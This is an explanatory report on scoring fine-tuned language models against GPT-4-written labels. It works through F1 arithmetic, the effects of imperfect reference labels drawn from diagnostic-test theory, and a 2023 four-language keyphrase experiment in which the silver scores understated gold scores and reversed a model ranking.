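# Using GPT-4 Labels to Score Fine-Tuned Language Models: How Large the Error Is and When It Misleads

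## What it means to score a model against machine-written labels

Developers usually judge a language model built for a single task by running it on a test set, a collection of texts kept out of its training, and comparing its output with the correct answers, called labels. Traditionally, people write the labels. A team without human-written labels can instead use a large language model (LLM), a general-purpose text model such as OpenAI's GPT-4, to write them. The team then scores its own model, usually a much smaller one, against those labels. The resulting score measures how closely the two models agree, even though it looks like an ordinary test score. Experiments are needed to determine how well that agreement reflects the real quality of the model being tested.

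Suppose a company sells software that sorts customer messages. Its classifier, a model that assigns each text to a category, picks out billing complaints so that a specialist can answer them first. The company made the classifier by fine-tuning, which means training an existing language model further on examples of one task, in this case English messages that its own staff had labelled. The existing model had already seen text in many languages, so the classifier also returns answers for Italian messages. An Italian client wants the product soon, but nobody at the company has labelled any Italian messages, so the company doesn't know how often those answers are right.

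This situation is common. Du, Advani and colleagues (2023) worked at Qualtrics, a survey-software company that often had few or no labels when deciding whether to launch in a new language. In *Effective Proxy for Human Labeling*, they tested GPT-4 as a stand-in for human annotators in four languages.

### Gold and silver labels

The company could hire Italian speakers to label a sample of messages. A gold label is one that human annotators write or agree on and that everyone then treats as the truth. According to *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), gold labels typically come from expert consensus or extensive quality control. A common check is to show the same message to several people and accept the label only if they agree. Tsymbalov (2025), in *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation*, describes this practice at a company whose classifier sorts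 Russian support chats into about 250 categories. Annotators make mistakes too, and some researchers doubt that their labels should count as the truth, but a score against gold labels is calculated as if they were all correct.

A silver label is a machine-written label used in place of a gold label. Some authors reserve the term for good machine labels. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) uses "silver" for labels from a consensus of annotators or a highly reliable automatic procedure, and "bronze" for labels from heuristics, dictionary lookups or weak models. Du and colleagues use "silver" for any label GPT-4 produced. This looser sense suits a team with no human labels, because the team cannot tell whether its labels are silver or bronze.

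To use an LLM as the labeller, the company draws, say, 1,000 Italian messages from its incoming traffic. It writes a prompt that defines a billing complaint and asks for a yes or a no, sends each message to the labeller with that prompt, and stores the replies. It also runs its own classifier, the evaluated model, on the same messages. A short program then compares the two sets of answers, just as it would if people had written the labels.

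The prompt can also contain worked examples, which is called few-shot prompting. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that presented GPT-3, gave 10 to 100 as the typical number of examples and stressed that they involve no further training. The model reads them as extra text, and its parameters don't change. A prompt with only instructions is called "zero-shot". Du and colleagues tried several numbers of examples and settled on 100 per language, each a survey response with its correct list of keyphrases.

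So the method sometimes still needs human labels. Somebody had to supply 100 correct answers in each language, and a company with no Italian labels must buy some, use English examples or use no examples. If it buys some, it must keep the labels it puts in the prompt separate from those it uses for checking. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that gold labels that leak into the prompt can inflate the measured agreement between the LLM and the human annotators.

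### From counts to a score

Suppose the comparison for the 1,000 Italian messages comes out like this (the numbers are invented).

| | Labeller: complaint | Labeller: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: complaint | 150 (true positives, TP) | 30 (false positives, FP) | 180 |
| Classifier: other | 50 (false negatives, FN) | 770 (true negatives, TN) | 820 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

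Precision is the share of the classifier's alarms that the labels confirm: TP / (TP + FP), or 150 / 180 = 0.83. Recall is the share of labelled complaints that the classifier caught: TP / (TP + FN), or 150 / 200 = 0.75. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 300 / 380 = 0.79.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A classifier with perfect precision that finds only a tenth of the complaints has an F1 of 0.18, whereas a plain average would give it 0.55. The formula leaves out the 770 true negatives, which makes F1 attractive for rare categories. Accuracy, the share of all messages on which the classifier and the labels agree, is 92% in the table, but a classifier that never flagged a complaint would still reach 80%, with an F1 of zero. With more than two categories, a team can compute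 F1 for each category and average the results to get the macro-F1.

In the table, "true" and "false" mean only that the classifier agreed or disagreed with the LLM's label. If the LLM missed a complaint that the classifier caught, the classifier's correct answer is counted as one of the 30 false positives.

Now let the company hire annotators after all and have them label the same 1,000 messages. They find 190 complaints, and the classifier, whose 180 alarms have not changed, turns out to have caught 160 of them. That leaves 20 false positives and 30 false negatives, and F1 is 320 / 370 = 0.86. This is the gold F1; the earlier 0.79 was the silver F1. The distance between them is the estimation error:

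estimation error = |silver F1 − gold F1| = |0.789 − 0.865| ≈ 0.075.

The mean absolute error (MAE), which Du and colleagues report, is the average of these distances over several languages or models. If the error were 0.075 in Italian and 0.025 in Spanish, the MAE would be 0.05. Because the MAE ignores the sign of each error, it doesn't show whether the silver scores were too low or too high. The direction matters for a launch decision, since a team can delay a working product if its scores are too low or release a broken one if they are too high.

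### When the output is a set of text spans

Some models return pieces of the text instead of a category. In keyphrase extraction, the task Du and colleagues studied, the model reads a survey response and lists the phrases that express its main points. F1 still applies, but it is computed over phrases instead of messages. A phrase in both the model's list and the labels is a true positive, a phrase only in the model's list is a false positive, and a phrase only in the labels is a false negative. True negatives have no natural count, because nobody lists the phrases that were rightly left out, but F1 does not use them.

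*An Analysis of Datasets, Metrics and Models in Keyphrase Generation* (2025) describes the usual way to decide whether phrases match, which is to put everything in lower case, cut words back to their stems so that "deliveries" matches "delivery", remove duplicates, and then look for identical strings. Some versions score only the first k phrases of the model's list and fill a shorter list up with wrong answers, so a model that offers three phrases, all correct, gets a precision of 0.6 at k = 5. Even after stemming, exact matching counts every near miss as wrong, as *Evaluating the Homogeneity of Keyphrase Prediction Models* (2026) points out.

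In the response "Delivery was late and the support team ignored my email", a human annotator marks "delivery" and "support team", while the model returns "delivery", "support" and "email". Exact matching gives one true positive, two false positives and one false negative, for an F1 of 0.40. Matching single words instead of whole phrases raises it to 0.67. If an LLM replaces the annotator and marks "support" instead of "support team", the exact-match F1 rises to 0.80, twice the score against the human labels, although the model's output is the same and both labels refer to the same thing. In extraction, a difference in where labellers start and end phrases is enough to produce a large estimation error.

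*ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that answers questions by highlighting passages in research papers, gives a starker example of how much scores depend on the matching rule. The gold labels mark two 45-character spans, 10 characters apart, in a 100-character text, and a system highlights the whole text. Span-level precision and recall are both zero because the highlight matches neither span exactly, while word-level precision and recall are 0.9 and 1.0. An extraction F1 therefore means little without its matching rule, whether people or a model wrote the labels.

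### Three uses of machine labels

LLM labels turn up in at least three roles, and evidence about one often gets quoted in support of another.

Machine-written labels most commonly serve as training data. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) used an LLM to extract 32,030 case outcomes from the judgments of UK employment tribunals and trained its models on those, but tested them on 1,128 claims labelled by a human expert. Errors in the training labels may therefore have made the models worse, but could not have made the test wrong. Recski and colleagues likewise fine-tuned a small model on spans marked by a much larger one, Qwen 3.6 35B, and then tested both on 100 human-annotated pairs of query and passage. The small model reached a word-level F1 of 53.6, and the larger model 46.7. If the test had treated the larger model's own spans as the correct answers, that model would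 have scored at or near 100, and the small model could hardly have scored higher.

LLMs also grade free text that has no single correct answer, such as summaries, translations or chatbot replies. This is usually called LLM-as-a-judge. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of 33 papers, separates "evaluator-oriented" uses, where an LLM assesses another system's output, from "annotator-oriented" ones, where it labels data directly. The survey lists biases that arise because a judge reads the output it is grading, including a preference for longer answers and for the judge's own.

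The third role, and the one at issue in the Italian case, is to supply the answer key. The labeller reads only the test item, not the evaluated model's answer, and a formula computes the score. SynthAVE is a test set of this kind, with 12,726 product descriptions in Spanish, French, Italian and German, each labelled by whether a stated attribute is correct, incorrect or impossible to determine. An automatic pipeline wrote the first labels and a panel of LLMs voted on them. Human experts settled the 1,416 items where the pipeline and panel disagreed and audited 400 of the rest, leaving 10,910 that no person inspected. Scarinci and colleagues put the accuracy of the final labels at 97.9%, but they still advise treating two systems as tied if their scores differ by less than about two points.

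In practice, these roles overlap. In one of Tsymbalov's set-ups, the LLM receives a chat message with the classifier's chosen category and outputs yes or no. This is closer to judging, and it provides less information than an answer key would, because a "no" shows that the classifier was wrong but not which category was right. Nobody can therefore calculate recall for the category it missed. In another set-up, the LLM picks one of the classifier's five most likely categories, and the company can use that choice both to check and to retrain the classifier.

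### Why teams do it, and what they decide with the result

Machine labels are much faster and cheaper to produce than human ones. *Automated Query-Product Relevance Labeling using Large Language Models for E-commerce Search* (2025) reports that outside annotators took two to three weeks to return their labels, while the best LLM configuration took a little over three hours. It estimates that each LLM label cost about 1/500 as much as a human one. Scarinci and colleagues paid $22.83 per 1,000 products for their whole panel, which cast 21 votes on each product. Human labeling also costs more with each added language. Du and colleagues note that covering two new subject areas in ten languages requires twenty new sets of labels. For some languages, finding annotators may be harder than paying them.

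The most obvious decision that depends on the score is whether to launch. In the invented example, the model's F1 is 0.79 on silver labels and 0.86 on gold labels. If the company requires an F1 of 0.80, it would launch in Italy based on the gold score but not the silver score. If it requires 0.75, it would launch based on either score, so the estimation error doesn't affect the decision. How much an error matters therefore depends on its size relative to the gap between the score and the threshold, and a team with only silver labels doesn't know the gold score.

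A second decision is where to spend money on human labels. A company entering six countries might rank the languages by silver F1 and hire annotators for the weakest. But a low silver score can come from a poor classifier or a poor labeller. If the labeller is at fault, the company may pay for annotation in a language where the classifier already works well.

Choosing between two models requires less accurate labels than measuring each model's score, since labels that lower both scores equally don't change the order. *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* (2026) scored classifiers trained on real notes, on synthetic notes and on a simpler synthetic baseline, first against silver labels and then against 250 notes that one of its authors had labelled by hand. The absolute scores changed but the order didn't, with macro-F1 on the hand-labelled notes at 0.60, 0.50 and 0.39. This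 is limited evidence, because the gaps are wide and only one person supplied the gold labels. *RoSE* (2025) developed a method for choosing between LLMs that generate training data when no human-labelled test set exists, and tested it in 11 languages.

*LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (Wang, Whitworth and colleagues, 2025) describes a model fine-tuned on about 2.6 million human judgments of how well a search result fits a query. Pinterest routinely uses the model to compare versions of its search engine in the United States, France and Germany. It labels 150,000 results in half an hour on one GPU. The lower cost of labeling allowed larger and better-designed samples, and the smallest change in relevance that an experiment could reliably detect fell from 1.3–1.5% to 0.25% or less. Pinterest still uses human labels for experiments that change the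 relevance-ranking model, to avoid potential bias.

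## Theory and simulation: what F1 measures when the answer key is wrong

An F1 score does not depend on which of the two sets of labels is the answer key. In the Italian example the classifier flagged 180 messages, the labeller marked 200, and 150 messages were on both lists. The denominator of the formula, 2TP + FP + FN, is the length of the classifier's list (TP + FP) plus the length of the labeller's list (TP + FN). F1 is therefore twice the overlap divided by the two lengths together:

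F1 = 2 × 150 / (180 + 200) = 0.79.

If we treated the classifier's output as the answer key and scored the labeller against it, precision and recall would swap, but F1 would still be 0.79. *RLIMS-P*, which describes a tool for finding facts about protein phosphorylation in research papers, uses this property to measure how well two human curators agreed on 34 abstracts. One curator's annotations had to serve as the gold standard, but F1 would be the same whichever curator was chosen.

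Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, list F1 as a synonym for the proportion of positive agreement between two observers. In their example, two obstetricians read 20 traces of fetal heart rate. The first calls 6 traces abnormal, and the second calls those 6 and 3 others abnormal, so F1 is 12 / 15 = 0.80. The score is the same whether the first obstetrician overlooked three abnormal traces or the second raised three false alarms. Likewise, a silver F1 doesn't show whether the labeller or the evaluated model is wrong when they disagree.

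F1 variants that give recall more weight than precision lack this symmetry. Keyphrase scores that pad a short list with wrong answers also lack it, because they pad only the model's list.

### The score of a perfect model

A perfect classifier outputs the gold labels, so scoring it on silver labels compares the same two sets of labels as scoring the labeller on gold. The two scores are equal because F1 doesn't change when predictions and reference labels are swapped. If the labeller has a gold F1 of 0.70, a perfect classifier gets a silver F1 of 0.70, and a company that requires 0.80 will not release it.

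The perfect-model score can be much lower than the labeller's accuracy suggests. *Label Accuracy in Electronic Health Records and Its Impact on Machine Learning* compared the diagnoses of gestational diabetes in hospital records with validated diagnoses. The study involved no LLM, but the hospital diagnoses are comparable to silver labels. They were right in 96% of 37,651 cases, but they missed 564 of the 3,952 validated diagnoses and included 771 false ones. Their F1 is therefore 6,776 / 8,111 = 0.84, which is also the score a perfect model would get against them. Correcting the labels in the training set barely changed the researchers' own model, but correcting the test set raised its measured average precision, which summarises precision across all alarm thresholds.

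Label errors limit the F1 of a model that doesn't repeat them. *Evaluating Encoder and Decoder Models for Extended Clinical Concept Recognition* rechecked 200 Japanese case reports, found that 8 needed a corrected gold label, and suggested that such errors may limit the F1 that any model can reach. But an exact copy of the labeller, mistakes included, scores 1.0. A model's silver F1 can exceed the labeller's gold F1, which is also the perfect-model score, only if the model makes some of the same mistakes as the labeller.

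### Predicting the silver F1 from error rates

Most evaluated models are neither perfect nor copies of the labeller. Predicting the silver F1 of such a model on a yes-or-no task requires five numbers. One is the prevalence p, the share of items that are truly positive. The other four are the recall and false positive rate of the evaluated model (r₁ and f₁) and of the labeller (r₂ and f₂). The false positive rate is the share of truly negative items wrongly marked as positive.

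The calculation also needs an assumption about how the errors relate, and the simplest one is independence given the truth. Among real complaints, the classifier is just as likely to catch the ones that the labeller catches as the ones it misses. Among other messages, a false alarm by one party makes a false alarm by the other neither more nor less likely. The share of items that both parties mark is then

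both = p × r₁ × r₂ + (1 − p) × f₁ × f₂.

The first term counts real positives that both catch, and the second counts negatives that both wrongly mark. The evaluated model alone marks a share p × r₁ + (1 − p) × f₁, the labeller marks p × r₂ + (1 − p) × f₂, and

silver F1 = 2 × both / (share the model marks + share the labeller marks).

Suppose 200 of 1,000 messages are complaints, a prevalence of 0.2, and every labeller and classifier marks exactly 200 messages as complaints. Each then has as many false alarms as misses, so its precision, recall and F1 are equal. A labeller with a gold F1 of 0.70 marks 140 real complaints and 60 other messages. A strong classifier with a gold F1 of 0.90 marks 180 real complaints and 20 other messages.

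If the strong classifier and the labeller make errors independently, both catch 200 × 0.90 × 0.70 = 126 of the same complaints. They also share an expected 20 × 60 / 800 = 1.5 false alarms, so the silver F1 is 127.5 / 200 = 0.64. A weak classifier with a gold F1 of 0.50 shares 70 real complaints and 7.5 false alarms with the labeller, for a silver F1 of 0.39. Silver F1 ranks the two classifiers correctly, but it shrinks the gap between them from 0.40 to 0.25 and makes the strong one look mediocre.

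### The product rule

When all parties mark the right number of items, the formula becomes much shorter. Write G for the evaluated model's gold F1 and L for the labeller's. Recall is then G for one and L for the other, and the false alarms, a share p × (1 − G) or p × (1 − L) of all items, spread over the 1 − p that are truly negative. Substituting these gives

silver F1 = G × L + [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − G) × (1 − L).

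The second term comes from false positives that the classifier and the labeller share by chance. When positives are rare, this term is close to zero, and **silver F1 is roughly the gold F1 multiplied by the labeller's F1**. At a prevalence of 0.2, this rule gives 0.63 for the strong classifier and 0.35 for the weak one, against exact values of 0.64 and 0.39. At a prevalence of 0.02, it is within 0.004 of the exact value for both. The rule fails when classes are balanced. At a prevalence of 0.5, the weak classifier is no better than chance and has a silver F1 of 0.50, but the rule gives 0.35.

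Under this rule, a good model's score drops substantially even when the labeller is good. If the model and labeller each have a gold F1 of 0.90, the model's silver F1 is about 0.81. Phrase extraction should be close to the rare-positive case, since a text contains far more possible phrases than key ones. However, two systems that choose wrong phrases from the same short response may well choose the same ones.

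Multiplying every model's score by the same L would never change their order, but the rule assumes that the labeller and the models all mark the right number of items. Real models often mark too few or too many. A labeller that marks too many favours models that do the same, even if their errors are independent. Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages are complaints, and the labeller marks 75 messages, 45 of them correctly. Classifier A marks only 30, all correctly. Classifier B marks 75 and gets 45 right, like the labeller, but its errors are independent of the labeller's. A is slightly better on gold labels, with an F1 of 0.75 against 0.72 for B, but scores lower on silver labels, with 0.51 against 0.55.

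### Rare positives

L also depends on prevalence, which the product rule does not show, so a labeller's F1 on one test set may not hold on another. Suppose a labeller catches 90% of the true positives at any prevalence. Its specificity, the share of true negatives that it leaves unmarked, is one minus its false positive rate. The perfect-model score then varies as follows.

| Prevalence | Specificity 99% | Specificity 95% | Specificity 90% |
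|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 5% | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.15 |

With balanced classes, it makes little difference whether the labeller marks 1% or 10% of the negatives as positive. At 1% prevalence, there are 99 negatives for every positive, so even with a small false positive rate, many of the positives in the answer key are wrong.

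A radiology simulation from June 2025 examined the same effect. In it, an LLM extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports, and those diagnoses serve as the reference for a diagnostic model. The simulation generated 10,000 synthetic cases at prevalences from 10% to 90%, varied the sensitivity (the medical word for recall) and specificity of both the LLM and the diagnostic model between 90% and 100%, and ran 5,000 random trials for each setting. At 10% prevalence, the observed sensitivity of a perfect diagnostic model fell to about 53%.

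The 53% can be checked with an example of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill. A labeller with perfect sensitivity and 90% specificity marks all 100 and also 90 healthy people. The perfect model flags only the 100 who are ill, which is 53% of the 190 in the answer key. The abstract pairs the 53% with a specificity of 95%, but this must be a slip, because 95% gives 100 / 145, or 69%. If the labeller also missed a tenth of the ill patients, the figure would fall only to 67%.

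At high prevalence, the labeller's errors distort specificity instead. If 90% of patients are ill and the labeller misses a tenth of those, the answer key lists 190 healthy people per 1,000 when there are only 100, and a perfect model's observed specificity is again 53%. F1 would fall only to 0.95, because it ignores true negatives.

The simulation found that observed performance was usually too low, and its discussion treats underestimation as the likely outcome in practice. The direction follows from the set-up, in which the errors are independent. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, proved that under independence an imperfect reference can never make the sensitivity or specificity of a useful test look better than it is. They also gave the size of the loss. Observed sensitivity falls short of true sensitivity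 by

(1 − p) × f₂ × (r₁ − f₁) / (share of items that the reference marks).

Only the reference's false positives can cause this gap, since it is zero when f₂ = 0. The labeller's misses do not bias observed sensitivity as long as they are independent of the model's, because they remove the same proportion of the cases the model caught and the cases it missed from the answer key.

The same arithmetic applies to estimates of how common something is. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) analyses how an LLM's labelling errors affect the estimated share of rule-breaking content on a platform. Lowering the LLM's recall from 90% to 50% reduces the estimate by 40% of the true value, however rare the violations are. False positives inflate the estimate more, relative to the true value, as violations become rarer. At a true prevalence of 1%, a false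 positive rate of 1% nearly doubles the estimate.

Error rates of this order are realistic for LLMs. In *Automated chest X-ray disease screening using large language models*, GPT-4o read 210 X-ray reports that a radiologist had also labelled. It correctly labelled 90.5% of the 126 reports that described disease and 96.4% of the 84 that did not. Those rates give the labeller an F1 of 0.94 on this sample, which was 60% positive. With the same rates, the F1 would be 0.81 in a population with 10% disease and 0.33 in one with 1%. These projections are uncertain because the specificity estimate is based on only three mistakes in 84 reports. A 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate runs from under 1% to about 10%, which at 1% prevalence corresponds to perfect-model scores from 0.69 down to 0.15. A small, balanced validation sample is therefore a poor guide to a labeller's F1 on a rare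 category.

Applying the same rates elsewhere also assumes that they stay constant. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* warns that an LLM may make errors more often on the high-risk, widely seen posts that count most in the estimate, in which case a validation set chosen for convenience gives the wrong rates.

For very rare classes, silver F1 can rank a useless classifier above a perfect one. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are complaints, and the labeller catches 90 of them but wrongly marks 990 of the rest. It labels 90% of all messages correctly. A perfect classifier gets a silver F1 of 180 / 1,180 = 0.15. A useless one that flags all 10,000 messages gets 2,160 / 11,080 = 0.19, although its gold F1 is only 0.02. So independence prevents silver labels from overstating sensitivity and specificity, but they can still overstate F1.

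### When the errors are not independent

Without the independence assumption, the error rates of GPT-4 and the fine-tuned model determine only a range for the silver F1, not its exact value, and that range can be wide.

In the earlier example of 1,000 messages with 200 complaints, the labeller catches 140 complaints and the strong classifier catches 180. Between 120 and 140 of these are the same complaints, since the classifier misses only 20. The labeller also raises 60 false alarms and the classifier 20, of which between 0 and 20 can be the same messages. The total overlap is therefore between 120 and 160 messages, and the silver F1 is between 0.60 and 0.80.

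For the weak classifier, which catches 100 complaints and raises 100 false alarms, the same reasoning gives an overlap between 40 and 160.

| Classifier | Gold F1 | Silver F1 if errors are independent | Lowest possible silver F1 | Highest possible silver F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Weak | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The strong classifier's true score of 0.90 lies outside the range of scores this labeller can give it, whatever the pattern of errors. The weak classifier can score far below or far above its true value, and at the top of its range it beats the strong classifier unless the strong classifier is also at its maximum.

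When every party marks the right number of items and positives are not too common, the limits have a simple form:

G + L − 1 ≤ silver F1 ≤ 1 − |G − L|.

Because of the upper limit, any model whose gold F1 is more than halfway from the labeller's F1 to 1 is certain to be undervalued. With a labeller at 0.70, this applies to every model with a gold F1 above 0.85.

In practice, a team has the opposite problem: it knows the silver F1 and wants the gold one. Since F1 is symmetric, G and the silver F1 can swap places in the formula. Suppose the silver F1 is 0.64 and the team knows that the labeller's gold F1 is exactly 0.70. The classifier's gold F1 could still be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.94. The labeller's overall F1 is not enough to determine the classifier's, so the team would also need to know where the two make their errors, or check some items by hand.

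Subtil and colleagues describe the departure from independence with two covariances, one for the truly positive cases and one for the truly negative cases. A positive covariance means that the new test and the reference tend to be right together and wrong together. Each covariance adds to the overlap in proportion to the size of its class, so shared errors raise the score while the imperfect reference lowers it, and the net effect can be positive or negative. In one of their examples, with values in the range of studies on chlamydia, tuberculosis and pneumonia, the new test has 90% sensitivity and specificity, the reference has 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and prevalence is 10%. Under independence, their formula gives the new test an observed sensitivity of 56%. Across all possible values of the covariances, it ranges from 48% to 100%.

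*Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2023) derives the tightest limits the data allow on a new test's sensitivity and specificity when nothing is known about the dependence between its errors and the reference's. In one example, the reference has 90% sensitivity and specificity, and the new test agrees with it on 90% of people, with the disagreements split evenly. A conventional study would report 90% sensitivity and specificity for the new test. The true values could be anywhere from 80% to 100%, so the new test could be better than the reference. If we also assume that the new test repeats at least half of the reference's errors, the upper limit drops to the conventional figure of 90%.

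### What medical tests show about independence

Evaluating a test against an imperfect reference is an old problem in medicine, and Obradović traces attempts to correct for it back to 1966. The early corrections assumed that the test and the reference make errors independently. Later researchers found that assumption hard to defend, chiefly because two tests often use the same sample or measure the same thing. For example, the tine and Mantoux tests for tuberculosis both rely on the body's reaction to tuberculin, so a patient with an unusual reaction can get a wrong result on both.

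Obradović's main case is BinaxNOW, a rapid COVID-19 test. In the final results of the study behind its US emergency authorisation, the rapid test missed 15.4% of the people who were positive on a laboratory PCR test. PCR is almost infallible when a swab contains virus, but sometimes the swab contains none, and a second swab from the same place will probably contain none either. Infected people whom both tests miss for this reason are counted as healthy, so they are left out of the rapid test's miss rate. Assuming that PCR catches 90% of infections and raises no false alarms, Obradović put the true miss rate between 20% and 23.9%. With such a reference, the observed miss rate would have been correct if the two tests' errors were independent, so the whole underestimate comes from the errors they share.

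A machine labeller and the evaluated model work from the same message, and neither has access to what the customer meant, so a misleading message can cause both to err. Evaluations of diagnostic AI often have this weakness even with human labels. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* reviewed 44 studies of models that detect inflammation around tooth roots in X-rays. In 34 of them, the reference was a reading of the same image the model was given, or the reviewers could not establish what the reference was. When the reference is a reading of the same image, a lesion that the image doesn't show is missing from both the answer key and the model's output.

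Two models' errors can be correlated even if the models share no training data or design, because some items are harder than others. Suppose half of the complaints are blunt and half are hints, and that the labeller and the classifier each catch 95% of the blunt ones and 45% of the hints. Each has a recall of 70%. If their errors were independent across all complaints, both would catch the same 49% of them. Instead, both catch the same 55%, even though their errors are unrelated within each kind of complaint. Subtil and colleagues mention the medical version, in which two tests both detect severe cases more easily than mild ones. They also note that the reverse can happen, when tests that are good at finding different groups of patients disagree more often than chance predicts, which lowers the score. The overlap between real language models' errors has to be measured.

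Dependence can also distort comparisons between groups, such as languages a company might expand into. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, studied COMPAS, a tool used in American courts to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The records show only who was arrested again, so some people who reoffended appear in the data as if they had not. The researchers asked what would happen if this hidden reoffending were more common among white defendants, by just enough to make the true reoffending rates of black and white defendants equal. For most ways of distributing the hidden cases between people the tool had rated high-risk and low-risk, the racial gaps in its error rates grew. For others, some of the gaps would close, but never all of them at once. The researchers could not determine from the observed data which distribution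 was correct.

Their limits apply directly to a labeller that misses positives but produces no false ones. In the Italian example, suppose the labeller's only errors were 20 missed complaints. The classifier's gold F1 would be 0.85 if it had flagged all 20 and 0.75 if it had flagged none. The silver F1 of 0.79 lies between these values, so it could be too high or too low even when the labeller is known to make only one kind of error.

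## The 2023 keyphrase experiment: GPT-4 labels against human labels in four languages

Measuring how far silver scores lie from gold ones requires scoring the same models against both kinds of labels, which Du and colleagues did in 2023 with two fine-tuned models in four languages. Every model scored lower against GPT-4's labels than against human labels, by 0.16 F1 on average and 0.31 at most. In English, the weaker model also scored higher than the stronger one against GPT-4's labels.

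GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the size of these errors is mainly of historical interest. But errors can still arise in the same way with any labeller that does the task worse than the model it is scoring.

### How the experiment worked

Qualtrics's own labelling team had marked the keyphrases in a large collection of survey questions and answers in ten languages. The researchers fine-tuned two models on this data: XLM-R base, a small multilingual model, and Curie, a version of GPT-3 that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's API. According to the paper, XLM-R base has 125 million parameters and Curie has 13 billion, about a hundred times as many.

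The researchers trained each model four times on the same data, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training. The spread between the four runs shows how much a score depends on those choices.

| Language | Training items | Test items |
|---|---|---|
| English | 28,000 | 2,206 |
| Spanish | 16,000 | 1,000 |
| French | 7,000 | 1,501 |
| Italian | 5,000 | 1,591 |

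To produce the silver labels, the researchers put 100 randomly drawn records per language into GPT-4's prompt and asked it for the keyphrases of new texts. That number had worked best of those they tried. Making that comparison requires some human labels, so a team without any could not have given GPT-4 the same help. The researchers ran the GPT-4 experiments only in English, Spanish, French and Italian because time was short.

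The last step was to compute each fine-tuned model's F1 twice on the same test answers, once against the human keyphrases and once against GPT-4's.

### Every silver score was too low

Each F1 in the table is an average over the four training runs.

| Model | Language | Gold F1 | Silver F1 | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | English | 0.705 | 0.392 | 0.313 |
| XLM-R | Spanish | 0.659 | 0.368 | 0.291 |
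| XLM-R | French | 0.765 | 0.661 | 0.104 |
| XLM-R | Italian | 0.571 | 0.378 | 0.193 |
| Curie | English | 0.480 | 0.410 | 0.070 |
| Curie | Spanish | 0.441 | 0.306 | 0.135 |
| Curie | French | 0.674 | 0.590 | 0.084 |
| Curie | Italian | 0.384 | 0.298 | 0.086 |

The mean absolute error is 0.225 for XLM-R and 0.094 for Curie. The labels for both came from the same GPT-4 prompt, so Curie's smaller error doesn't indicate better labels. Du and colleagues suspected that it resulted from low F1 scores.

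Across the four runs of a given model in a given language, silver F1 varied by at most 0.009 and gold F1 by at most 0.013, whereas the smallest error in any run was 0.066. All 32 silver scores were lower than the matching gold scores. The error is therefore systematic, and averaging over more training runs would not have removed it.

Differences between seeds reflect only randomness in training, though, because the test answers stayed the same. The paper reports no confidence intervals to show how much the scores would change with a different sample of answers. With at least 1,000 answers per language, sampling is unlikely to explain errors of 0.1 to 0.3, but it could affect small differences between two silver scores.

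### GPT-4 was worse at the task than the models it scored

The perfect-model score here is GPT-4's own gold F1, which Du and colleagues report in a separate table, as part of another experiment.

| Language | GPT-4's gold F1 (the perfect-model score) | XLM-R silver F1 | Curie silver F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.427 | 0.392 | 0.410 |
| Spanish | 0.319 | 0.368 | 0.306 |
| French | 0.596 | 0.661 | 0.590 |
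| Italian | 0.356 | 0.378 | 0.298 |

On gold labels, both fine-tuned models beat GPT-4 in all four languages, XLM-R by 0.17 to 0.34 and Curie by 0.03 to 0.12. This is less surprising given that GPT-4 was given 100 examples per language, while the fine-tuned models were trained on thousands labelled by the same team.

The silver scores were much closer to GPT-4's own gold F1 than to the gold scores of XLM-R and Curie, which they were supposed to estimate. All eight are within 0.07 of GPT-4's F1, with an average difference of 0.03. They differ from the gold scores of XLM-R and Curie by an average of 0.16.

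XLM-R's silver F1 in Spanish, French and Italian is higher than the perfect-model score, which is the silver F1 it would have had if it had made no mistakes. A model can only score higher than that by repeating some of GPT-4's mistakes, so XLM-R must have returned some phrases that only GPT-4 had marked, left out some that only the human annotators had marked, or both.

### What a team would have decided

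In English, XLM-R leads Curie by 0.225 on gold labels, the widest gap in any of the four languages, but Curie leads by 0.018 on silver labels. Curie's silver lead holds whichever training runs are compared, since XLM-R's best silver score is 0.397 and Curie's worst is 0.410. That lead might disappear in a new sample of survey answers, but a tie would be nearly as misleading to a team choosing between the models.

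Low labeller quality alone doesn't explain the reversal. If both models' errors had been independent of GPT-4's, the product rule would predict a silver F1 of about 0.30 for XLM-R and 0.20 for Curie, which would rank them correctly. Both models agreed with GPT-4 more than predicted, and Curie's excess was more than twice XLM-R's. Curie, also an OpenAI text generator, may have shared more of GPT-4's mistakes. Or Curie and GPT-4 may have returned lists of similar length, while XLM-R returned longer or shorter ones. The published results don't include phrase counts, precision or recall, so they can't show which explanation is right.

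A wide gap between two models therefore doesn't guarantee that silver labels will rank them correctly. In *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services*, the machine labels matched the human labels on only 69% of the 250 checked notes, but the classifiers stayed in the same order, with gaps of about 0.10. In the English keyphrase test, however, a gap more than twice as wide disappeared.

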